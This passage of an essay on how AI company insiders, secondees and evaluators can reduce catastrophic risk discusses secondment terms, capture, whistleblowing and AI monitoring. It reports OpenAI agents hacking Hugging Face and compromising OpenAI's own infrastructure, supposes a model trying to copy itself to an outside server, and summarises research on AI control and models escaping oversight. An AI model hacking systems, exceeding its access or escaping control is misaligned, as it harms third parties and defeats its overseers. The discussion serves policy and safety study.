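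### What fellows may tell their coaches

Most of what this engineer knows about the monitor is rightly confidential, since a description of what it misses could help someone evade it. She can keep to general terms, as she did here, but the coach may then give generic advice or miss the real problem. If the coach signs a confidentiality agreement with the company, the two can talk in detail, but the company must first approve the coach and can later withdraw approval. A coach from inside the company needs no such agreement but answers to the same executives. A former employee would understand a vague description better than most people but usually still owes the company confidentiality.

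These agreements also affect what a fellow can do if the project fails. In a 2024 open letter reported by The Hill, current and former AI company employees complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They added that whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

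Fellows also need to know what the programme will do with what they tell it. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, Stein-Perlman offered staff confidential calls about their companies' safety policies and put potential whistleblowers in touch with lawyers and former employees. A commenter asked for strong evidence that he could keep a secret, given how much callers would be risking. Stein-Perlman replied that he had no way to demonstrate this, but that whistleblowers could get good advice from others without trusting him.

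A court order may force a programme to break a promise of secrecy. OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofit critics, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative. A programme can protect its fellows by keeping few notes, though it will then have less to show a funder. It can also send sensitive questions to a lawyer, whose conversations with clients have legal protection that a coach's do not. But lawyers cost more and may know little about getting a rota adopted.

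### Whether the employer knows

With the employer's consent, an engineer can attend a programme's retreat during working hours, mention the programme when looking for a sponsor and perhaps get permission to discuss details. In exchange, the company gains influence over the curriculum and learns which employees are worried enough to apply. It could then consult those employees or keep them away from sensitive projects. It may also approve only projects it is comfortable with.

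She could instead join in her own time without announcing it, if her contract allows it. The company then has no veto, but she has to explain her new ideas without saying where they came from, and her sponsor can't take part in the follow-up. Active concealment is worse because, if a manager found out that an outside organisation had been secretly coaching staff to change the company's practices, even a harmless rota would look like infiltration, and other safety-minded employees might come under suspicion too.

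Whether a programme should seek the employer's consent depends on the kind of help it offers. A project usually needs that consent, or at least openness with the sponsor. Employees who are organising or considering disclosure need privacy, which they would lose if the programme sought their employer's approval.

### When staff of rival companies meet

A peer group is more useful if its members come from several companies, because someone has often already tried what another member is planning. But such a group also brings competitors' employees together, and antitrust law forbids competitors to agree not to compete. A conversation about release dates or research plans could become evidence of such an agreement. Two people told the New York Times that OpenAI and Anthropic already feared antitrust trouble if they agreed between themselves to pause. The AI Leadership Collective's idea of a cross-company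 review board would have been at particular legal risk if it let one company's staff influence a rival's release.

A programme can avoid most of the problem by running a separate group for each company, but it then loses the comparisons between companies that make a peer group worthwhile. A mixed group can write an agenda, rule out release dates, prices, hiring and unreleased models, and have a lawyer check it. The lawyer would easily approve the engineer's rota, because knowing how to keep a rota going has little competitive value, but would not approve a plan to delay training. Lawyers add to the cost, and people speak less freely when one is listening.

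Alexander suggests a bolder approach that relies on unions, since negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. For example, OpenAI's researchers might refuse to build a model design that is harder to monitor, and Anthropic's might promise to strike if their own company built it, so neither company would need to fear that the other would get ahead. He admits that this example may be legally borderline, particularly if it looked like a covert deal between the two chief executives, and that formally recognised unions have broader exemptions. He would welcome a borderline case anyway, because he expects the courts to be slow and any penalty to be weak. A fellowship should not take that legal risk on behalf of people who signed up for coaching, though employees may decide to take it themselves.

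### Protection from retaliation

Alexander warns that if an employee raises a concern internally, gets nowhere and then leaks, the company can easily connect the leak to the complaint. Companies also check how often each employee opened a leaked document. AIWI describes how OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to identify employees who had access to leaked information.

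An employee can also come under suspicion without having leaked anything. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and gave each a different reason, according to Wiblin, who found the reasons weak. The company later cited a larger breach of trust but would not say what it was. Alexander writes that OpenAI had accused them of leaking details of experiments with a new model design, and that the accusations now seem to be false. If he is right, being hard to replace did not protect the researchers as individuals, though he sees the case as another reason to organise.

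AIWI advises insiders to see a specialist lawyer before they raise anything, even internally, because doing so can put their jobs at risk. In the six cases it names, one person still works for the company where they raised concerns, and another won two legal cases but remains unemployed. All six are whistleblowers whose cases became public, and three were at companies other than the main AI developers, so their cases are weak evidence of how risky it is to propose a rota.

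A fellowship could pay for one legal consultation per fellow at the start, but this would take a noticeable share of each fellow's $10,600 budget and might frighten people whose projects are harmless. The programme could keep its membership confidential, but then fellows could not cite it when they look for a sponsor. Or it could accept only uncontroversial projects, which would protect fellows best but rule out some of the changes most worth making.

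### What the funder wants

The AI Leadership Collective said openly that it aimed to reduce catastrophic risk. This may put off managers who consider such fears exaggerated, and employees who care more about privacy or bias may not apply. A programme with the same aim could attract more people by calling itself leadership training for responsible AI, but it would then be asking them to risk their standing for a purpose they hadn't agreed to.

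The funder's other activities also matter, because a donor who pays for the coaching may also campaign to slow AI development or hold shares in a competitor. 80,000 Hours advises company staff while its podcast host, Wiblin, publicly urges them to object loudly and sometimes to quit. An employee can read those views before booking a call and take them into account. If a programme doesn't tell its fellows about its funders' aims, they may first learn of them when a manager asks whom they have been working for.

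## Secondments, pay and independence of judgement

A secondee's contract names both employers, but it is harder to know whose interests will influence the secondee's judgement after a year at the host company. That depends partly on who pays the secondee, who can end the posting and who controls what the secondee may publish.

### How a secondment works

The home employer and the host sign an agreement, and the worker accepts the posting in writing. The worker's employment contract continues throughout. The home employer keeps paying the salary and often bills the host for some or all of it. The host supplies the desk, computer accounts and daily instructions. The home employer still decides on promotion, discipline and dismissal, although the host can normally end the posting early.

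The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) sets out the terms of a scheme that places technologists in government. Fellows spend 12 months in a team at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, building open-source tools for officials. Applicants need a British employer and a contract with that employer that outlasts the fellowship, so they all have a job to go back to. The scheme reimburses actual salary costs up to £85,000 a year. Meta is one of the partners, so an AI company is helping to place people in a ministry, the reverse of the placements that concern catastrophic risk.

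The agreement also has to settle who owns the results. An employer normally owns what its employees create at work, so unless the agreement says otherwise, the home employer might claim code that a secondee wrote on the host's systems. A frontier AI company would insist on owning anything built on its models. The home employer would want to keep the methods its secondee arrived with, such as a way of checking whether a model can recognise a test.

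Confidentiality is harder, because the secondee owes it to both sides. A government scientist on a company's testing team might learn that an unreleased model gives real help with making a pathogen. Her ministry would want to know immediately. Unless the agreement lets her report it, she must either breach the company's confidentiality or withhold a danger from her employer. Before a posting begins, a university should also negotiate what its academic can publish, because returning after a year with nothing to publish leaves a gap in their record.

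The right to return makes a secondment safer for the worker than a job at the company, but how much safer depends on the job they can return to. An agreement may guarantee the same grade rather than the same post, and a small nonprofit may have lost the funding for either by the time the secondment ends.

The usual terms compare as follows, though contracts vary:

| | Secondment | Permanent job | Outside research contract |
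|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary from the home employer, often reimbursed | Salary from the company, usually with shares | A fee from the company |
| Daily direction | Host | Company | Contractor, within an agreed task |
| Ownership of results | Usually the host, except for what the secondee brought | Company | Whatever the contract provides, often the company |
| Publication | Agreed in advance | With the company's permission | Agreed in advance |
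| Afterwards | Return to the home employer | No guaranteed job elsewhere | The next client |

Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) defines a consultant's services through a separate statement of work. A contractor on such terms can decline work outside that statement, but has no reason to attend a team's discussions of anything else. An employee hears those discussions and can change teams to pursue a concern, but may lose their salary and unvested shares if they press it too hard. A secondee can hear much of what an employee hears and has less to lose by objecting.

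Keeping an outside title does not make someone a secondee. Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* announces that the newsletter's author will start at OpenAI in July, leading a new team on frontier AI policy, while remaining a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. The author is taking a new job at OpenAI rather than being lent to it by the think tank.

### Joint projects and short visits

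There appears to be no standing scheme for secondments into a frontier AI company. No government institute, university or nonprofit openly offers its staff a regular posting from which they return, though companies may have made private arrangements. Research partnerships and visits by outside evaluators do exist.

The UK AI Security Institute's partnership with Google DeepMind is a good example of the first. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a memorandum of understanding that extends two years of model testing into shared research. DeepMind will give the institute access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two will hold technical discussions and publish joint reports. They will study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how models can harm people's wellbeing even when they follow instructions correctly,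 and how AI might affect the labour market.

The announcement doesn't mention secondments. An institute researcher on the monitoring project presumably still has an institute manager, who can tell the researcher to drop it. If DeepMind seconded the same researcher, a DeepMind manager would set the work, perhaps on a system the company planned to use the following month. The secondee would see how the company behaves when a deadline approaches. A researcher who stayed at the institute would learn this only if the company chose to describe it, but would have less reason to see things the company's way. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* likewise describes voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes, not an exchange of staff.

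University sabbaticals come closer. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, spent an extended sabbatical running a team at Anthropic that tested models for alignment, then went back to his professorship. He had a job to return to, but his leave was not part of a scheme that others could apply to.

Evaluators' visits are better documented. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, according to METR's *Updates*, which published the results in March 2026. An Anthropic employee had started the collaboration. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted its two visitors during a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a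 broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

That summer OpenAI also let three investigators examine how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days on the premises, and OpenAI had defined the week under investigation. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for fixing the problem. The investigators had to make sense of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, by Semafor's count. That was far too much for three people to read in six days, and they relied heavily on AI agents to do it. METR's chief scientist told The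 Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that this AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

Under OpenAI's November agreements, evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the visiting team and chooses which staff they may question. The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. Reuters reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has the lowest of three tiers of access at Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish.

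These visitors are not secondees, but their terms are the best available guide to what a secondee could expect. These terms suggest that a company will more readily offer either generous access or broad publication rights than both. METR's current team at Anthropic is the main exception.

### How capture happens

Capture, the gradual drift towards the host company's outlook, can happen without a bribe. An evaluator who once wrote that a company had not shown a model to be safe might start writing that further evidence would be welcome, and sincerely believe the new wording is fairer, which it may be. 80,000 Hours warns that people who join a company thinking it takes AI risk too lightly may come to take the risk lightly themselves, partly for social reasons, but adds that colleagues can also change someone's mind with good arguments. An outsider often can't tell which has happened.

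Daily contact is the most common way a secondment can weaken independence of judgement. It is unpleasant to write a damaging report about people who have patiently answered your questions for months and whose help you will need again next week.

METR is unusually frank about this pull in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and a good deal of non-public information. The companies couldn't veto the report, but each could redact its own information or withdraw without a public announcement. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

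Any careful author might have cut the same claims, and METR stands by its findings. But METR takes no money from AI companies, so the influence it describes came from needing their cooperation, and a rule about pay would not have removed it.

The hope of a permanent job can also weaken a secondee's independence. A secondee on a civil service salary may sit beside colleagues who earn several times as much, and the managers they ought to challenge decide who gets an offer. Anthropic already hires many of its research fellows after watching them work. People also move the other way, as Joe Benton did from Anthropic to METR, so a secondee who impresses the host won't necessarily end up there. But the prospect of a job can make a secondee more tactful even if nobody promises one.

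#### Shares and silence

Company shares affect permanent staff more than secondees, who would normally receive none. Employees usually earn them over several years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some stay longer than they think they should because leaving is so expensive, a problem it calls "golden handcuffs". Shares also give employees a personal stake in whether a release is delayed.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or admit that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth.

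Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published company documents, some bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take such equity back. Within days of the first report, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

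If OpenAI is right that it never took back any units, the threat worked without being enforced. Such an agreement could also have distorted the public evidence for a long time. Readers who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI could not know that many had promised not to, because the promise was secret. When OpenAI backed down, it left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place.

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At that price, an employee with 50,000 shares had about $4.15 million and would lose $415,000 if a safety finding cut the share price by 10 per cent. Staff could only guess at such figures before the listing, but they can now work them out from the share price every day.

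The listing may also weaken employees' financial ties to the company. Companies usually bar staff from selling shares for some months after a listing, but employees can then sell their vested shares and invest elsewhere, leaving them with less money at stake if they object or resign. Unvested shares still give them a reason to stay. Securities law also bars staff from trading on important information that the public lacks, so a researcher who knows of a serious unpublished finding may have to keep shares they would rather sell. American law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. That would help someone who believed the company was misleading investors about safety, but not someone who only thought a lawful release was reckless.

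### Banks, reactors and aircraft

Older industries have stationed safety staff inside companies for decades. In banking, the US Federal Reserve and other regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out what its supervisors had missed and why. Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, based on interviews inside the New York Fed, found excessive deference to the banks, a habit of seeking consensus that weakened objections, and a fear of speaking up. One interviewee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting work.

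A later dispute suggests that the New York Fed's attempt to change did not entirely succeed. In 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs, then fired her after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* used the recordings in 2014. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her because of her findings, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account of Goldman was right.

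Later studies give a better idea of how much an examiner's employer matters. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared state and federal supervisors who take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often. The study linked the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to weaker resources. It found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied savings banks that lost much of their supervision when a regulator moved an office in the 1980s. Those banks took more risks and failed more often, so even imperfect supervision was evidently much better than none.

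Bank examiners have legal powers that no AI evaluator has. They can demand documents, and their agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business. Beim found that examiners deferred to banks even though the banks could not remove them. An evaluator who works at a company's invitation has more reason to defer, because the company can decline to invite them again.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns resident inspectors, usually at least two, to each nuclear power plant. The plant's owner must give them a free office and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to. The commission pays the inspectors, forbids them to own shares in the companies they oversee and generally limits them to seven years at one plant.

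These protections did not help at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The resident inspectors had seen signs of the acid without recognising what they meant. The commission had suspected that plants of this type might have cracks and wanted early inspections, but it let Davis-Besse run some weeks past its original deadline. Its inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision, though the chairman disputed this. Officials at headquarters made that decision, so it cannot be explained by the resident inspectors living near the plant.

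Nuclear inspectors know roughly what a sound reactor looks like, because there are written limits for leaks and pressures and a plant hardly changes from year to year. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of a safe model, and the systems they evaluate change within weeks. They are therefore more likely than nuclear inspectors to miss something out of ignorance, and less able to prove that a company has broken a rule.

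The closest parallel to an insider is in aviation, where the company's own employees do the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain Boeing engineers to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. Before 2009, the FAA appointed these engineers and dealt with them directly. Under the system that followed, Boeing chose and managed them. The House transportation committee's 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX cites a 2016 company survey in which 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

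Two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The committee found that some of the authorised engineers knew about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the flight control software, long enough to lose the aircraft. It found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. The engineers had expertise and access that outsiders lack, and a formal duty to a body outside the company, but Boeing set their pay and managed their careers.

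The committee could not show that a different reporting line would have prevented the crashes, which had several causes. The FAA relied on these engineers in place of some of its own checks, whereas nobody has yet given an AI company's safety staff a regulator's legal duties. The danger for AI would arise if a government cut back its own testing because a company already employed many safety-minded people.

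### Which safeguards would help

Rotation limits the friendships that build up at one company, but it also loses knowledge. A seven-year limit, which suits a nuclear plant, would be useless at an AI company, where few people stay that long. If Beim's interviewee was right about three weeks, capture can begin even during a short posting. The banking evidence supports alternating institutions as well as individuals, because the gap between state and federal ratings became visible only when different employers examined the same bank. Two organisations could take turns sending secondees to one AI company and compare what they report.

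Pay from the home employer has stronger support, including a large experiment. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded a limit on particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors became far less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

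Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from the AI companies they evaluate. METR refuses the companies' money but accepts free use of their models. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies should pay evaluators a fair market rate so that a proper industry can develop, provided the fee never depends on the result. More than 100 AI researchers proposed a similar minimum in a September 2026 letter, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They would ban payments that depend on an evaluator's findings, and any other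 significant business between the evaluator and a frontier company.

Even a flat fee gives the evaluator a reason to want the next contract. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their joint effort, and a consultancy would be reluctant to endanger that. If a secondment were one of many, the host could reimburse the home employer without creating much pressure. But a nonprofit that depended on the reimbursement for a quarter of its budget would be as reluctant as the consultancy to endanger the arrangement.

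Banning secondees from holding shares is a small burden and easy to justify. Apollo Research already keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluations of that company. Anthropic's listing makes such a ban harder to follow, because anyone can now buy the shares and many pension funds will hold them. A sensible rule would forbid direct holdings and exempt broad funds.

A ban on shares would do more harm if it covered permanent safety staff. Some good researchers would choose to make models more capable rather than test them if only the first job came with shares. A company could instead pay safety staff the same amount in cash, or let them sell their shares early on a fixed schedule. They would still want to keep a well-paid job, but either option would make their wealth depend less on the next release.

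A second reporting line lets the worker raise concerns with someone outside the host's management. A secondee already has one through the home employer, provided the confidentiality terms let them use it. Boeing's experience shows that this protection can be incomplete. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over the authorised engineers, and Boeing changed how it managed them. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 found fewer opportunities for interference, but Boeing could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking it used for layoffs. An employee with two reporting lines will probably listen more to whoever sets their salary, and in this respect a secondee is better placed than Boeing's engineers were.

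Companies have reasons to restrict that second line. They fear that visitors will carry secrets to a rival. In 2026 METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they discuss it under a code name. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic is closed off even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. A home employer could similarly name one or two managers whom the secondee may always consult, and have the host clear them in advance.

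The host's own staff must also feel free to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The researchers believe the company fired them for their safety advocacy, which it denies. Whoever is right, employees who remember the case may say less to a visitor, even if the visitor's contract is generous.

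Guaranteed publication is an evaluator's strongest protection because the company cannot suppress the result, but it helps only if the guarantee covers what the evaluator is likely to find. Apollo Research may publish its conclusions about OpenAI, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

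A secondee could hardly expect the right to publish everything, since much of the work would be the host's ordinary business. A more realistic guarantee would let the home employer publish, on a fixed date, what the secondee worked on, what the host refused to show, and whether either side ended the posting early. The host and the home employer would have to agree to these terms before the posting starts, because once the secondee is partway through a project, the home employer has a reason not to risk the posting by pushing for them.

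## How a few employees could lower catastrophic risk

To lower a company's risks, an employee has to change what that company or other companies do. Even a completely independent judgment of the risks does not reduce them by itself.

### Routes from an insider to lower risk

Employees can lower risk most directly by putting safety measures in place. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's team working on the safety of advanced AI, told Wiblin in December 2025 that company safety teams probably do more than anyone else to make AI systems technically safe. His team has plenty of ideas but struggles to get them into the product. Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights for its model, Gemini, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as answering quickly and handling several languages. A change meant to make the model safer can unexpectedly interfere with another requirement,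 so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to adjust, but they can't solve every problem. Shah therefore increasingly needs people who will get an obvious improvement adopted, rather than people who want to find the ideal one and write a paper about it.

Insiders can also produce evidence of danger by testing models that outsiders have not seen. A worrying result may persuade colleagues who had dismissed the risk as speculation. It helps if the company has already decided how it will respond to a bad result. Before every launch, Google DeepMind checks whether the model will, for example, incite violence or help someone write a suicide note, and Shah says the company won't launch a model that does badly enough on these checks.

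Evidence about catastrophic risk is easier to dispute. Shah has looked into the reported cases of models scheming against their developers and thinks most are not much like the real danger, a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. He suggests in the transcript published by 80,000 Hours that in some cases the model may just be playing an evil AI from science fiction. If the head of a safety team finds these results unconvincing, an insider can't expect a sceptical executive to act on them at once.

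Some research lowers risk at companies where its author has never worked. Shah says that the outside research most useful to Google DeepMind has probably been Redwood Research's work on AI control. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood offered a better way to think about which models to trust and how to test whether the monitoring works. An insider at one company could help a rival in the same way by publishing a method. But an insider's best work may depend on company secrets. Tan (2026) suspects that the companies have alignment research they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models.

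A few employees could also keep the company's leaders informed, because advice about AI safety goes out of date. Shah recalls that two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to a model's training data so that the model could later help with such research. Opinion then moved towards filtering it out, since it might teach the model how a malicious AI behaves and which defences its developers plan to use. An executive who had heard only the earlier advice could make things worse while trying to help. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt doubts that ordinary employees can sway high-stakes decisions by pressing Anthropic's leaders, but thinks that evidence could change those leaders' views.

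Finally, an insider may be present when a crisis forces a decision. Suppose a company catches one of its models trying to copy itself to an outside server. The executives may have only days to decide whether to keep using the model, and they will probably turn to people they know and plans that already exist. An insider with a tested plan could have more influence that week than in the previous two years. This route is the hardest to assess in advance, because nobody can know whether the crisis will come or who will be involved in the decision. Employees also don't always use a crisis to press for caution. Brookings notes that when one AI company's board fired the chief executive, the staff secured the executive's return by threatening to leave en masse.

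### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research worried that too much thinking about AI safety assumed a responsible company with a large lead over its rivals. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), he considered a much worse case.

Shlegeris began with a very cautious company, which might aim for less than a 1 per cent chance that its AIs escape its control in the first year of use, and less than 5 per cent even if a model tried pretty hard to defeat the safeguards. He thought competition would probably keep companies from meeting this standard. In his scenario, the company is in a great hurry and bad at safety. It occasionally talks about the risks of AI but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models might turn against it, though ten of its employees do.

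These ten employees have little political capital, but they have some freedom because the company, like many start-ups, lets people act on their own initiative. They can keep their measures in place as long as the company finds it easier to put up with the ten than to fire them. The measures therefore have to be cheap. They also have to demand very little of other staff, because the company will undo anything that makes other people's work harder. A measure can be complicated if the ten are the only ones who have to operate it, but anything that other teams must use has to be very simple.

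Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could still substantially reduce the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company's AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, cheap measures would prevent a fifth of such catastrophes, and the ten have a 50 per cent chance of getting those measures adopted. On average they would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would be a remarkable achievement for ten people if the catastrophe is human extinction. If their chance of success is only one in twenty, the reduction shrinks to 0.05 percentage points. And if cheap measures would not stop a capable model, the ten would not reduce the risk even if they got the measures adopted.

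The ten employees' priorities depend on how their company compares with its rivals. If it is clearly ahead, more responsible companies could develop safety methods for the ten to bring in. If several companies are level and some are careless, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company, since people elsewhere can do the research that benefits everyone. In either case, far more worried people will be outside the company than inside, and Shlegeris wants those outside to prepare methods that a small team could adopt on a low budget.

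### How much the ten would have to work with

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagined ten employees with 3 per cent of their company's computing power, which several commenters thought was too much. Ten people among about 1,000 researchers are 1 per cent of the staff, so 1 per cent of the computing power would be a natural first guess. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to use the higher figure, probably Ryan Greenblatt, argued that many of the employees' requests would look reasonable to colleagues who didn't share their fears. For example, monitoring how people use AI inside the company also serves other purposes.

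Shah also started from 1 per cent but lowered his estimate to about 0.3 per cent. He argued that the ten would not be doing the work that needs the most computing power, and that the company would presumably value their work less than that of its other researchers. At the other estimate of 3 per cent, each of the ten would have three times an average researcher's share, while at 0.3 per cent each would have less than a third of it.

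OpenAI's record supports the lower estimate. In 2023 the company publicly promised its superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it then had. About half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One commenter added that 3 per cent of a company's computing power is probably more than OpenAI had promised, because the promise covered only what the company had at the time, spread over four years. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, a fifth of the old total is 2 per cent of the new one. A careless company is unlikely to give ten employees with little standing more computing power than OpenAI gave a team it had publicly promoted.

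Shah didn't think this settled much, since he believes a team can do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent. His main objection was that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. The systems are complicated, and even finding out how one works means interrupting someone. Another commenter agreed, describing companies where people move on as soon as something barely works. Anyone who wants to change it must then offer a benefit worth the risk of breaking it.

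One reply was that Shah had generalised too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Another was that the ten would mostly deal with AI used inside the company, which involves fewer constraints than a public product. Shah himself allowed an exception for monitoring that reviews internal use after the fact, because it would make some people's work only slightly harder and the team could combine it with analysis the company wanted anyway. This exception is substantial, since OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor AI internally now, and outside evaluators found flaws in their systems that give a small team plenty to fix.

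The commenters came closer to agreeing on what kind of people the ten would have to be. One, addressed by others as Zac, thought Shlegeris greatly overestimated the influence of safety-minded staff at such a company. Shah agreed that ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much, though a very well-selected group might. A reply conceded that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual among AI safety people. This is a problem for research fellowships, which select and train people mainly for research. The AI Leadership Collective planned coaching that was closer to what the ten would need.

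Another commenter feared that a company might separate its teams so strictly that safety staff could not learn what the others were doing, or might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it saw them as troublemakers. If AI came to do most of the work, a tiny trusted group might build the most powerful system in secret. Shah replied that poor communication is normal in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people and needn't be deliberate. He would bet that more employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with this than disagree. Ten sociable people could partly overcome ordinary confusion by asking around, but they could do nothing about a project they didn't know existed.

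Shlegeris has become less enthusiastic about the plan. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still thinks it reasonably likely that a few employees using methods that require only small sacrifices from companies will be an important source of safety. But he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He also worries that looking at the problem from the companies' side has led him to think too much about using weak influence and too little about achieving major changes.

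### What earlier ethics staff ran into

Before catastrophic risk became a concern at AI companies, other employees were trying to make AI products fairer and more accountable. Like safety-minded staff, they often had a goal their colleagues approved of but little authority to pursue it. Two interview studies describe what happened to them.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. They recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and 21 of the 26 worked in the United States. More than half worked alone on their initiatives. Eleven volunteered for the work on top of their official jobs, and some had trouble explaining it in their performance reviews.

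The interviewees' companies mostly acted when outsiders forced them to, above all after terrible publicity. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a product before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. In those companies at least, a few people with evidence but no mandate produced a lasting change. Elsewhere the outcome depended heavily on who raised the concern. Several people said that others listened to them because they were senior, and one volunteer could not get ethical concerns heard because more senior people made the decisions.

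For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviewees described their colleagues as mostly agreeable, but ethics staff ran into trouble when their advice might delay a launch, because product managers controlled the time and money and had deadlines to meet.

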